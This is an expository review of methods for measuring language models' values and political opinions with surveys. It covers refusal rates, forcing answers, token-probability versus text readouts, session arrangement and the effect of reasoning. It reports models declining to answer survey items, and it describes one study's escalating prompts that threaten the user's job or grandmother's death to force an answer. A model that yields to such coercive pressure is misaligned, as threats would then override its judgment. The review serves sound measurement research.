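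Rewording one question avoided some refusals but made the answers noisier across the panel. AceGPT sometimes refused to rate the importance of God, so Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" instead. With this wording, the item had the highest median noise-to-signal ratio of the ten, 1.45. The ratio fell to 0.95 when they restored the survey's own wording.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, provide better evidence on recent commercial models. They gave ten model configurations 53 items from the European Social Survey, including the 21-item PVQ, 20 times each, and asked for a whole number on the scale. They dropped eight items from the comparison because at least one model never answered them.

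| Model | Refused or invalid, all 53 items | Refused or invalid, the 45 shared items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Mistral Large | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning | 9.5% | 8.9% |
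| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 11.2% | 11.4% |

At these rates, GPT-5.5 gave about 49 unusable replies out of 1,060. About 45 of them were on the eight dropped items, so the model was apparently avoiding certain topics. Mistral Medium 3.5's unusable replies were spread almost evenly across the questionnaire and may have more to do with the format of its answers.

Most of the eight items concern controversial topics or specific institutions. They include the two that people skipped most often. One asks respondents to place themselves on a left–right scale (14.9% gave no answer), and the other asks how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (13.2%).

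Dropping the eight items also changed how the models compared. Wightman and colleagues score how closely each model's answers match those of 50,116 Europeans, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.607 to 0.581, while Claude Opus 4.7's stayed at about 0.75. The gap between them therefore grew from 0.14 to 0.16, even though both models' answers were the same as before.

Whether a model refuses can also depend on who seems to be asking. In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users revealed their political views in small talk before asking about abortion. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position for 35% of strongly conservative users and for almost nobody else. Gemma 4 31B refused everyone, and GPT-5.5 answered and moved towards each user's view. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that missing answers depended on the experimental condition.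 Gemini 2.5 Flash often gave no answer in the conditions about fracking. A researcher who compares personas or framings after dropping refusals may therefore be comparing different sets of items.

### What models did in 2024 when free to decline

By early 2024, twelve studies had given language models the Political Compass Test, and ten had used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. Röttger and colleagues tested ten models without such an instruction. They showed each model each of the 62 statements with its four options and asked for the model's opinion, using a temperature of 0.

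Three of the four GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions never chose an option, and the fourth did so once. Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, also never chose one. The Llama 2 models chose an option for between 6.5% and 45.2% of the statements. The two versions of Mistral-7B chose one most often, for 71.0% and 75.8% of them.

Röttger and colleagues then added four increasingly forceful instructions. The first told the model to answer only with the label, and the second added that it had to pick one of the four options. The third warned that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth that the user's grandmother would also die.

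Instructions that pushed harder for an answer did not always produce more answers. One Mistral-7B version answered every statement under all four instructions, and the GPT-3.5 versions answered at least 80.6%. Both GPT-4 versions still gave few or no valid answers. The Llama 2 models answered under the two plain instructions but stopped when the instructions included threats. A study that used the third instruction on all ten models would therefore have been missing most of the answers from some models.

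The answers models gave when forced were unstable. Röttger and colleagues used the third instruction and rephrased the opening question in ten ways, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Depending on the phrasing, Mistral-7B switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. Mistral's overall position moved from −3.6 to −6.0 on the economic axis, where negative scores are left-wing.

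Finally, the researchers removed the options and had GPT-3.5 and Mistral write ten short opinion pieces, such as blog posts, on each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in its own prose. Mistral did so with 23. No statement moved the other way, so the difference may partly reflect a general tendency to agree when choosing from a list or to disagree when writing an opinion piece. Because the writing prompts told the models to take a clear stance, the comparison shows the effect of the format and not of the freedom to decline.

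### Have refusals become rarer?

On the same test, newer models almost always give a number when the prompt demands one. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the 62 statements to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in three languages, four times each. They obtained 3,711 of the 3,720 planned answers. Eight were missing because of technical limits on the number of requests, and one reply was not a number.

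This is a big change from the GPT-4 versions that Röttger and colleagues could not force to answer, though the prompts differ. But it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would choose a side if it were free to decline, because Levy Yeyati and colleagues asked for a single digit and cut replies off after five tokens, which left no room for a disclaimer. No one appears to have repeated the 2024 test on 2026 models while leaving them free to decline.

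On the European Social Survey, the rate of refusals and invalid answers did not generally decline in newer models. It fell from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 but more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, to about a fifth of responses.

Models' refusal rates on other political tasks do not reliably predict their refusal rates on questionnaires. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measures how often models decline to help with political requests. Claude Opus 4.7 declined 3% of them, far below its rate on the survey. DeepSeek V4 Pro declined 7% of the requests, compared with 1.2% on the survey. Six models' refusal rates on the writing tasks about the Swedish election ranged from 0.1% to 2.9%.

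### Should a researcher force an answer?

The main argument for forcing an answer is that every model then has a score on every item, and a model cannot improve its apparent agreement with people by skipping the questions on which it differs from them. A refusal may also be little more than a trained phrase. If a model replies that it has no opinions but picks the same side every time someone insists, that preference can affect its users, who may insist too. Timoneda's scripted users press twice for a direct answer to resemble ordinary conversations.

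Röttger and colleagues object that a forced answer is weak evidence of a model's values if the model would not take a side by default, because it may never give that answer otherwise. Forcing an answer can also make a model differ from the people it is compared with, since they are often free to skip a question. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), about 13% of human respondents gave no answer on each of eight policy questions, while the simulated respondents answered all of them.

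A questionnaire can measure a model's values poorly even when the model answers nearly every question. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports the largest response biases in models that refused less than 1% of the time.

Forced answers are good evidence of what a model does when a user insists. But to treat them as part of the model's value profile, a researcher would need to show that they stay the same across several wordings of the instruction, and the answers of 2024 models often changed. Reporting the refusal rate for each item would also let readers see which scores depend on forcing.

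Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, avoid the choice by measuring refusal and opinion separately. They let models respond freely to 105 political statements, and a second model sorted the responses into four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer". GPT-3.5 fell into the last category 92.55% of the time and Llama 3.2-1B 55.02%. The first stage of their analysis estimates how likely a model is to avoid each statement. The standard formula for this kind of estimate is

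P(avoid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid political statements, b is the level of θ at which it avoids this statement half the time, and a is how sharply the probability of avoiding it rises around that level. The second stage places the model on a left-right scale using only the responses that took a position.

In the second stage, both models fell between the liberal and conservative versions of themselves that Wachter and colleagues had trained. For GPT-3.5, this placement is based on only about 7% of its responses. The sorting scheme has no neutral category, so the other 92.55% probably includes many balanced answers as well as refusals.

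## Does the method of reading the answer matter?

A researcher can read the probabilities a model assigns to tokens such as "A", "B" and "4" instead of its reply. This gives a score even when the model would refuse to answer, but that score may differ from the answer the model would have given in words.

### Three readout methods

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, by Siqi Shen and colleagues, compares the three usual methods. Each gives a probability P(i) for every answer option *i*.

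The first-token method looks only at the position where the answer begins. The model gives every token a raw score there, called a logit (*l*). A softmax turns the logits of the option labels into probabilities that add up to 1, and leaves out all other tokens:

P(i) = e^(l_i) / Σ_j e^(l_j)

The sequence method scores the complete answer, such as "A. Very important". It uses the probability *p* of each of the answer's *n* tokens, given the tokens before it. From these it computes the perplexity, which is high when the model finds the answer surprising, and then rescales the inverse:

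PPL(i) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(−1/n)

P(i) = PPL(i)⁻¹ / Σ_j PPL(j)⁻¹

The text method has the model write *N* replies and counts how many choose each option:

P(i) = n_i / N

If a reply names no valid option, Shen and colleagues divide it equally among all the options.

Suppose a model gives ten replies when asked how important leisure time is. Three begin with an option letter, and the other seven begin with a phrase such as "As an AI". One of the ten names no option.

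| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the whole answer | Tokens | Perplexity | Replies out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Very important | 0.12 | 0.108 | 4 | 1.74 | 2 |
| B. Rather important | 0.15 | 0.075 | 4 | 1.91 | 3 |
| C. Not very important | 0.02 | 0.016 | 5 | 2.29 | 4 |
| D. Not at all important | 0.01 | 0.008 | 6 | 2.24 | 0 |

The three formulas turn these figures into the following probabilities.

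| Option | First token | Sequence | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.40** → 2nd | **0.29** → 1st | 0.225 |
| B | **0.50** → 1st | 0.26 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.22 | **0.425** → 1st |
| D | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.025 |

Each method gives a different answer. The first-token method gives B, because its letter is the most likely. The sequence method gives A, because after writing "B." the model continues with "Rather important" only half the time. The text method gives C, the most common choice in replies that begin with a phrase.

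The sequence probabilities are also nearly equal, because taking the *n*th root brings them closer together. D even scores higher than C, although the model is half as likely to write D, because D's answer is longer and its extra words are easy to predict, which lowers the perplexity. If the options count as 1 to 4, the mean answer is 1.73 with the first-token method and 2.38 with the sequence method. The sequence method therefore gives the least enthusiastic mean of the methods, although its top answer is the most enthusiastic.

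The text method can miss unlikely options. Shen and colleagues point out that an option with a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing in five replies at a temperature of 0.7. With two options, that temperature lowers the option's probability from 10% to about 4%. Libovický found that switching between greedy decoding and sampling also changes WVS results.

### The three methods on 206 WVS questions

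Shen and colleagues asked ten chat-trained open models 206 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (WVS). The models were Bloomz-7B, Falcon-7B, Mistral-7B v0.3, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B, 14B and 72B). They also tested some Mistral, Llama and Qwen models without chat training. For the text method, they sampled ten replies at a temperature of 1.0.

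The study used three prompt styles. The default prompt has an instruction, the question, the options and the cue "Answer:". The second adds "Certainly! I would select option" after the cue, which makes a letter the natural next token. The third begins with a solved example that asks which animal lives in water. The study also changed the option labels, either reversing them so that "Very important" had the letter D instead of A, or replacing the letters with a set such as 0 to 3.

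To compare two prompts, they used the mismatch rate and the Jensen-Shannon distance. The mismatch rate counts only changes in the top answer. If a model gives two options probabilities of 10% and 90% under one prompt and 40% and 60% under another, the top answer is the same and the mismatch is zero. The Jensen-Shannon measure also registers the shift in probabilities. It compares each distribution, P and Q, with their average, M:

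JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(i) log₂(P(i)/M(i))

This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the example it is 0.09. (The distance is strictly the square root of this quantity, but Shen and colleagues use both names.)

The sequence method was the most stable when the labels changed. When the prompt style changed, it had the lowest Jensen-Shannon distances on every model and lower mismatch rates than the other methods on Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. Neither the text method nor the first-token method was consistently more stable across prompt styles, but the text method was more stable on Llama and Qwen when the labels changed. Larger models were more stable with all three methods. Models that were sensitive to the prompt style were usually sensitive to the labels too. The correlation between the two mismatch rates was .90 for the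 first-token method and .93 for the text method.

The formula may account for part of the sequence method's advantage. Suppose two answers have four tokens each and every token after the letter is certain. One prompt makes A 16 times as likely as B, and another makes B 16 times as likely as A. With the first-token method, A's probability falls from 0.94 to 0.06. With the sequence method, it falls only from 0.67 to 0.33, because the method takes the fourth root of the 16-to-1 ratio, which is 2 to 1. The top answer changes in both cases, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.68 with the first method and 0.08 with the second. This would explain why the sequence method did better on every model when measured by divergence, but only on some when measured by changes in the top answer.

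Stability alone is also a poor reason to choose a method. Shen and colleagues note that a method giving every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but uninformative. So they also checked whether the results moved towards a country's survey answers when the prompt described a person from that country. For most models, the first-token probabilities moved furthest towards those answers. None of the methods predicted the models' ratings of concrete actions well.

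With the first-token method, the choice of which token to read can matter more than the prompt. Models treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens, and some, such as Bloomz, put more probability on the one with the space. Reading one instead of the other can change more than half the answers, even with the same model and prompt. Shen and colleagues counted both versions in their main experiments.

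### When the first token contradicts the reply

First-token scoring dates from before chat models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that researchers ranked the answer options by probability because early models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were often impossible to interpret. Chat training removed much of this problem but introduced another, since a chat model may begin with "Sure" instead of an option, or decline to answer.

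In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the two methods disagree. They put 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys to three Llama 2 chat models and three models from the Mistral family, asking each question with its options in ten orders. For most of the models, they matched written replies to the options with a classifier that was 99% accurate in tests.

For Llama 2 7B, the most likely first letter differed from the written answer in up to 66.2% of cases. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the mismatch was as low as 13.3%. Llama 2 7B refused up to about half the questions. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but many remained when refusals were excluded. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced but did not eliminate the mismatch for five of the six models.

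Adding a solved example to the prompt made the problem worse for most models. When the example ended with "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B chose C about 85% of the time by the first-token method, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only asked it to start with a letter. Shen and colleagues' example ends with "D. Fish", which doesn't suggest a value but could still bias models towards D.

Wang and colleagues also found that, for every model except Mixtral, written answers changed less than first-token answers when the order of the options changed. Llama 2 7B's written answers may have been steadier partly because it often refused to answer.

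First-token scoring is still unreliable with newer models. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods of getting answers from Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models in *Survey Response Generation*. The models predicted how real Americans and Germans answered political surveys, producing 32 million answers across four formats. The options were either written out or labelled, and appeared in normal or reversed order. The table shows how well a model's answers agreed across the four formats, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

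| Method | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, with only valid options allowed | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Written choice, with only valid options allowed | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free reply, which the model then classifies | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Ahnert and colleagues advise against methods based on token probabilities. Their results favour written answers more clearly than Shen and colleagues' do, possibly because the tasks differ. A prompt that describes a strong Democrat leaves little doubt about how that person voted, while a model answering for itself may not clearly prefer any answer. None of the eight methods scores the whole answer, so the study does not test the sequence method.

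Switching between written answers and token probabilities does not remove response bias either. Meyer and colleagues found a link between reversed items and inconsistent answers with both methods.

### What closed models allow

The first-token and sequence methods need probabilities that the companies behind closed models often withhold. Ahnert and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface returns probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens, so it may return none for an unlikely option. A user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities). A user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, could get logprobs by turning reasoning off, but not while forcing the answer into a fixed format.

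Google's Gemini 3.x models no longer return token probabilities, by design, according to a reply to J_Kvt's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents a way to use Claude through OpenAI's software, lists requests for token probabilities as "ignored". Using Claude this way also allows only one reply per request, so sampling ten replies takes ten requests.

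The text method is therefore the only one of the three that works across the main commercial models. Researchers can also ask a model to write down a probability for each option. In Ahnert and colleagues' study, these probabilities matched the spread of answers within groups of people well. But they were predictions about other people, and a model's stated probabilities for its own answers may differ from how often it gives those answers.

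### Separate prompts or a single session

Each of these methods can read an item in a fresh conversation or in one that contains other items. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, who developed *QSTN*, distinguish three arrangements. They differ in what the model has seen when it gives answer *aᵢ* to question *qᵢ*:

| Arrangement | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Single item: a new conversation for each question | qᵢ |
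| Sequential: one question after another in the same conversation | q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁, qᵢ |
| Battery: all questions in one prompt | q₁, …, q_n, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁ |

In a battery, even the first answer can depend on the last question.

The most direct comparison on value items is Hyland and colleagues' test of GPT-4o-mini, in which most PVQ-RR values were internally consistent only when the items shared one prompt. A model can produce this pattern by repeating its earlier answers. Suppose it is equally likely to rate each of three benevolence items 4 or 5. In separate conversations, the answers are independent and Cronbach's alpha is about 0. If the model sees its first answer and repeats it 80% of the time on each of the other two items, alpha rises to about .76, close to the PVQ-RR's average in people. The mean rating is 4.5 in both cases. High consistency within a session is therefore weak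 evidence of a stable value.

Kreutner and colleagues ran a larger comparison on a related task. Ten open models answered as 7,530 participants in an American election survey, rating their feelings towards 16 social groups from 0 to 100. Asking about the groups together in a battery rather than as single items barely changed how far the predictions were from individual participants' answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average error was 17.9 points with single items and 17.7 with a battery. The battery had a larger effect on the spread of answers within subgroups, bringing it about 8% closer to the human spread. Gemma 3 4B did better with single items.

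The other questions seem to have given the models something to compare each group with. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings of gays and lesbians were further from the middle of the scale when it rated them alone than when it also saw the questions about other groups. Human participants gave more neutral answers too. A battery also needed only one request and 723 input tokens per participant, instead of 16 requests and 4,288 tokens.

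Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, tested newer models on the WVS itself, but had them predict real respondents' answers from each respondent's background and some of their other answers. Grouping related questions in one prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy from 50.5% to 55.1% when the researchers supplied one known answer per question. Accuracy also rose for Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-4.1. However, with a grouped prompt, the model could answer each question using the known answers supplied for all the others, so the gain does not come only from putting the questions in the same session. Grouping at random helped less than grouping by topic.

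*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a model may ignore part of a long prompt or give each item less attention. Asking questions together rather than separately can change even newer models' answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares the two arrangements on a task without value items, and reports significant differences on many criteria across a set of models that includes GPT-5.

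When a model answers all the items in one session, their order can change its personality profile, just as it shifted Gemini's ratings in the Korean media-use survey. *CAPE* (2025) compares personality questionnaires with the items in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating through the traits. The profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable, while those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted, especially when the items were grouped by trait. A researcher who uses a single session can test for this effect by repeating the questionnaire in several item orders.

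## Does reasoning before answering change the scores?

Just as a model's earlier answers in a session can influence its later ones, any reasoning it writes before answering can influence the answer.

### How reasoning could change an answer

Reasoning before answering lets a model weigh considerations, such as income and family when it is asked whether work should always come first. It also puts text between the list of options and the answer, which might weaken a preference for a certain letter or digit. But reasoning can also commit the model to whatever sounds good. If the model wrote about the duty to help others, a low rating for helping others would not fit what it had already written.

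Evidence that reasoning pushes models towards socially approved answers is indirect. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) reports that nine models' ratings on a personality questionnaire lean strongly towards such answers, but this finding is about ratings in general, not the effect of reasoning. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports that o1-mini and o3-mini, two OpenAI models trained to reason, score higher on benevolence than the company's GPT models. The study suggests that step-by-step reasoning may reinforce such values, although the models also differ in other ways.

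Whether the reasons come before or after the answer may also matter. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), models decided whom to save in trolley dilemmas. They appealed more to duties and rules when reasoning before the choice, and more to outcomes when explaining it afterwards.

Researchers can prompt an ordinary chat model to write out its reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting) or use a newer model trained to reason before it replies. The newer models often reason in text the user does not see, and a setting controls whether or how much they do it. Results from one method may not hold for the other. For example, a prompt that asks for a "justification" may lead the model to defend an answer rather than look for one.

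### One questionnaire, four setups

Libovický tested prompted chain of thought with his 143 WVS questions on four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen2.5). Each model answered both with a number alone and after reasoning, using greedy decoding and sampling in each case. The table shows the mean squared distance between the models' answers in English and the average US answers, on his 0-to-1 scale.

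| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoned, greedy | Reasoned, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the distance between the USA and the UK is 0.009, and the distance between Germany and Iran, the furthest apart of the six countries in the study, is 0.069. When Mistral reasons before answering, it is as close to the USA as the UK is to Czechia (0.022) with sampling, but more than two and a half times as far from the USA as Germany is from Iran with greedy decoding. Two researchers could therefore use the same model and questions and reach opposite conclusions about whether it answers like a Western population.

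Reasoning before answering can even change which country Mistral most resembles. With greedy decoding, its number-only answers in English are closest to the USA, while its reasoned answers are closest to China (0.152).

The comparison with countries puts greedy decoding at a disadvantage. A country's average combines the answers of more than a thousand people, but a greedy run gives one answer per question, like a single respondent. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, an individual's expected squared distance from their country's average is 0.09, about the same as Mistral's number-only result. Sampling produces many answers per question. If Libovický averaged these before squaring the difference, as his results suggest, most of the variation between runs would disappear.

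This does not explain why reasoning doubled Mistral's distance under greedy decoding, since both greedy setups give one answer per question. The way greedy decoding handles an argument may be responsible. Suppose a model rating the importance of God from 1 to 10 can start in three ways:

| Opening argument | Probability | Rating that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Faith holds communities together | 40% | 9 |
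| Belief is a personal matter | 35% | 5 |
| Morality does not need religion | 25% | 4 |

Sampling gives an average of 6.35 (0.40 × 9 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.25 × 4). Greedy decoding always follows the first argument and answers 9, although most of the possible arguments lead to a score of 5 or lower.

Reasoning affected the models differently. With sampling, it brought three of them closer to the US averages but doubled EuroLLM's distance from them. With greedy decoding, it moved EuroLLM's answers closer to the US averages in English but further away in German, where the distance rose from 0.284 to 0.369.

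The choice of metric can also reverse a conclusion. When Llama 3 gave only numbers, sampling reduced the squared distance from 0.098 to 0.073. But it raised the KL divergence, which compares how the answers are distributed across the options, from 1.71 to 2.99.

Libovický recommends chain of thought with at least 100 samples per question, partly because chatbot users usually get replies longer than a single number. That is a reasonable argument for measuring reasoned answers. A closer match to human averages is a weaker argument, because a model's own values may not be close to those averages.

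### Human averages without human patterns

Average scores do not show whether a model's answers to different questions are related in the same way as people's answers. Suppose half of a population says yes to a question about religion, and half says yes to a question about traditional families. A model that says yes to each question in half of its sessions would match both averages, even if its combinations of answers differed from those in the population.

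| | Yes to both | No to both | One yes, one no | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.2 |
| Model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.8 |

The averages show no difference, but the model's answer to one question predicts its answer to the other much better than a person's would.

Libovický introduced the self-correlation distance to detect such differences. He calculates two tables of correlations between every pair of questions, one across the model's sessions and one across the people of a country. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the tables (the Frobenius norm). In the example, the correlations differ by 0.6, and the pair appears twice in each table, so the distance is √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85.

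The same norm, applied to a single table, measures how strongly the answers correlate overall. For US respondents, the norm is 1.66. Libovický must have rescaled his figures, because each question's correlation with itself would alone bring the norm of a 143-question table to about 12. The figures are therefore useful only for comparison with one another. The results below are for sampled answers in English.

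| Model | Overall correlation, number only | Overall correlation, reasoned | Distance from USA, number only | Distance from USA, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| Mistral | 1.77 | 2.80 | 1.17 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM | 2.55 | 2.97 | 1.56 | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3.33 | 1.52 | 2.13 | 1.25 |

The distances between countries range from 0.64 to 0.95, so every model is further from the USA than any two of these countries are from each other. Mistral with reasoning has the closest averages of any setup, but its answers correlate with each other far more strongly than people's do. With reasoning, Llama 3's overall correlation is almost the same as the Americans', but its distance is 1.29, so different pairs of questions must be correlated.

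Libovický ran each session as a single conversation, so the model's earlier arguments were still in its context when it answered later questions. This may explain both of Mistral's results. If early arguments favor tradition in one session and personal freedom in another, and later answers stay consistent with them, the answers within each session will be correlated. The average over many sessions can still be close to the human average, because the two kinds of session offset each other. The sessions would then resemble a population of committed traditionalists and liberals, with few people in between.

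Reasoning does not always strengthen the correlations. Qwen2.5's answers correlated most strongly when it gave only numbers. This could happen if the model tended to repeat high numbers in some sessions and low ones in others, and did so less when it reasoned first.

### Why did reasoning matter so little in two-option scenarios?

Didenko and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their study of scenarios with two defensible options. When they enabled reasoning in Grok 4 Fast, Mistral Medium 3.1 and three Russian models (Alice AI LLM, A-vibe and T-Lite), between 90% and 97% of the choices stayed the same.

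Didenko and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not meaningfully alter a model's value profile. Still, if 10% of the choices changed in the same direction, a score would move by 0.10, about a third of the gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring of their 20 models. They left the reasoning condition out of their analysis of rankings, so it is unclear whether reasoning would have changed any model's rank.

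The two studies also use different metrics, one measuring agreement between two modes and the other distance from people, but this probably isn't enough to explain the gap. If 70% of Americans say yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that says yes has a squared distance of 0.09, and one that says no has 0.49. If reasoning changed a tenth of such answers from yes to no, the average distance would rise by 0.04. Mistral's rose by 0.094 under greedy decoding, which would require almost a quarter of the answers to change.

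Model size is not a convincing explanation either. A-vibe and T-Lite have the same internal dimensions as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, so they are about as small as the models in the WVS study. But they are newer, and their training may have made their answers steadier.

The item format probably matters more. If reasoning lowers a model's support for an action from 80% to 60%, its preferred choice stays the same when there are only two options, but its rating on a ten-point scale could fall by two points.

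*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) provides some support for this. Madur gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning turned off and on. Each model gave a two-option verdict and chose one of six labels, such as "utilitarian", for the ethical framework it had used. Madur repeated each scenario three times in each mode and compared the most common answers from the two modes.

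| Model | Average reasoning tokens per reply | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

All five models changed the framework more often than the verdict. Some of this difference is noise, because repeated runs in the same mode also disagreed more often about the framework than about the verdict. The figures don't show which model is most affected by reasoning in general. Claude wrote only 33 reasoning tokens on average, so its 1% is little evidence of what longer reasoning would do. Gemini still did a minimal amount of reasoning in the "off" setting.

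The most likely causes of the gap are therefore the graded scales and the single long conversation in the WVS study. Nobody seems to have tested them separately. Asking the same WVS questions one per conversation, with and without reasoning, would show how much of the gap comes from the long conversation.

### Shifts in particular values

Apparently no one has published PVQ or MFQ scores for the same model with reasoning off and on. The closest study, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), assigned 242 WVS questions to Schwartz's ten values and added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. On average, hedonism rose by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047, while power fell by 0.014. The scores appear to run from 0 to 1, so the largest of these shifts would be a little under 0.3 points on the PVQ.

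Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning pushes models towards conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and self-enhancement (power and achievement). Those three figures support this only weakly, because hedonism, which rose most, lies between self-enhancement and openness to change in Schwartz's circle, and power, a central self-enhancement value, fell.

Reasoning may not make a model's behaviour match its stated values any better. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between the values models state and those their responses express. That distance was slightly larger with reasoning (0.1785) than without (0.1685).

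### Does reasoning make answers less sensitive to the prompt?

There is little evidence that reasoning before answering makes the order of the options matter less, as it should if reasoning made a model attend more to the content of a question. Zheng and colleagues found that prompted chain of thought did not remove the option bias in exam questions. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) later varied the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 5 on forced-choice questions. More effort changed neither how strongly the model's choices concentrated on one option nor how often it stuck to one position.

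Results for other kinds of sensitivity are mixed. Madur included ten pairs of scenarios that differed only in wording. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine pairs both with and without reasoning, which left little room for improvement. He also varied details such as a person's race or occupation in ten further scenarios. DeepSeek's verdict depended on these details in three scenarios without reasoning and in one with it. For GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5, the number fell from two to one. These differences of one or two scenarios could easily be due to chance.

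Zhang and colleagues put models in situations with different social and economic pressures and measured how much the models' value scores changed. Reasoning reduced this overall sensitivity from 1.58 to 1.39, which is a 12% drop, though they report it as 8%. Sensitivity to situations involving risk rose by 13%.

When models simulate survey respondents, reasoning has little effect on accuracy but can change the spread of answers. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), reasoning changed accuracy by at most two percentage points, but the variance of Gemma 4's answers rose from 83% of the human variance without reasoning to 93% with it. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) finds no significant difference in accuracy between direct answers and prompted chain of thought. The chain-of-thought answers clustered heavily on certain options, especially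 in Llama 4.

A reasoning setting does not guarantee that the model reasons. In the experiment with Claude Opus 5, only 21.8% of replies at maximum effort contained visible reasoning. In another run, conducted in Korean with reasoning explicitly enabled, 68.3% did. Researchers who compare scores with reasoning "on" and "off" therefore need to report how many answers included reasoning and how long that reasoning was.

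## Do ratings, forced choices and free text show the same values?

When a model gives a high rating to helping others, with or without reasoning first, it is only describing itself. Few users ask for such descriptions. They ask for advice, and that is how a model's values affect them. Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 argued against statements that it agreed with in multiple-choice form. Other researchers have since compared questionnaire scores with the actions models choose and the replies they write.

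### One value in three formats

In Schwartz's theory, benevolence means caring for the people close to you. A researcher could look for it in at least three ways. This example is invented, but the family in it comes from a scenario in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*.

| Format | What the model sees | What the researcher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | It is important to them to help the people around them. How much is this person like you? | A number from 1 to 6 |
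| Choice | A man's wife wants her elderly parents to move in. Should he (A) prepare a room or (B) find an assisted-living home nearby? | A counts towards benevolence |
| Free reply | My wife wants her parents to move in with us. What should I do? | The values that a person or program finds in the text |

A model can rate every value equally highly, so ratings don't force a trade-off. The forced choice does, but only between actions someone else wrote, and a model could pick B because it predicts that the parents would get better care there. The free-text reply is closest to ordinary use, but it may recommend both actions or neither, and someone has to decide which value it expresses.

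### The same situations in each format

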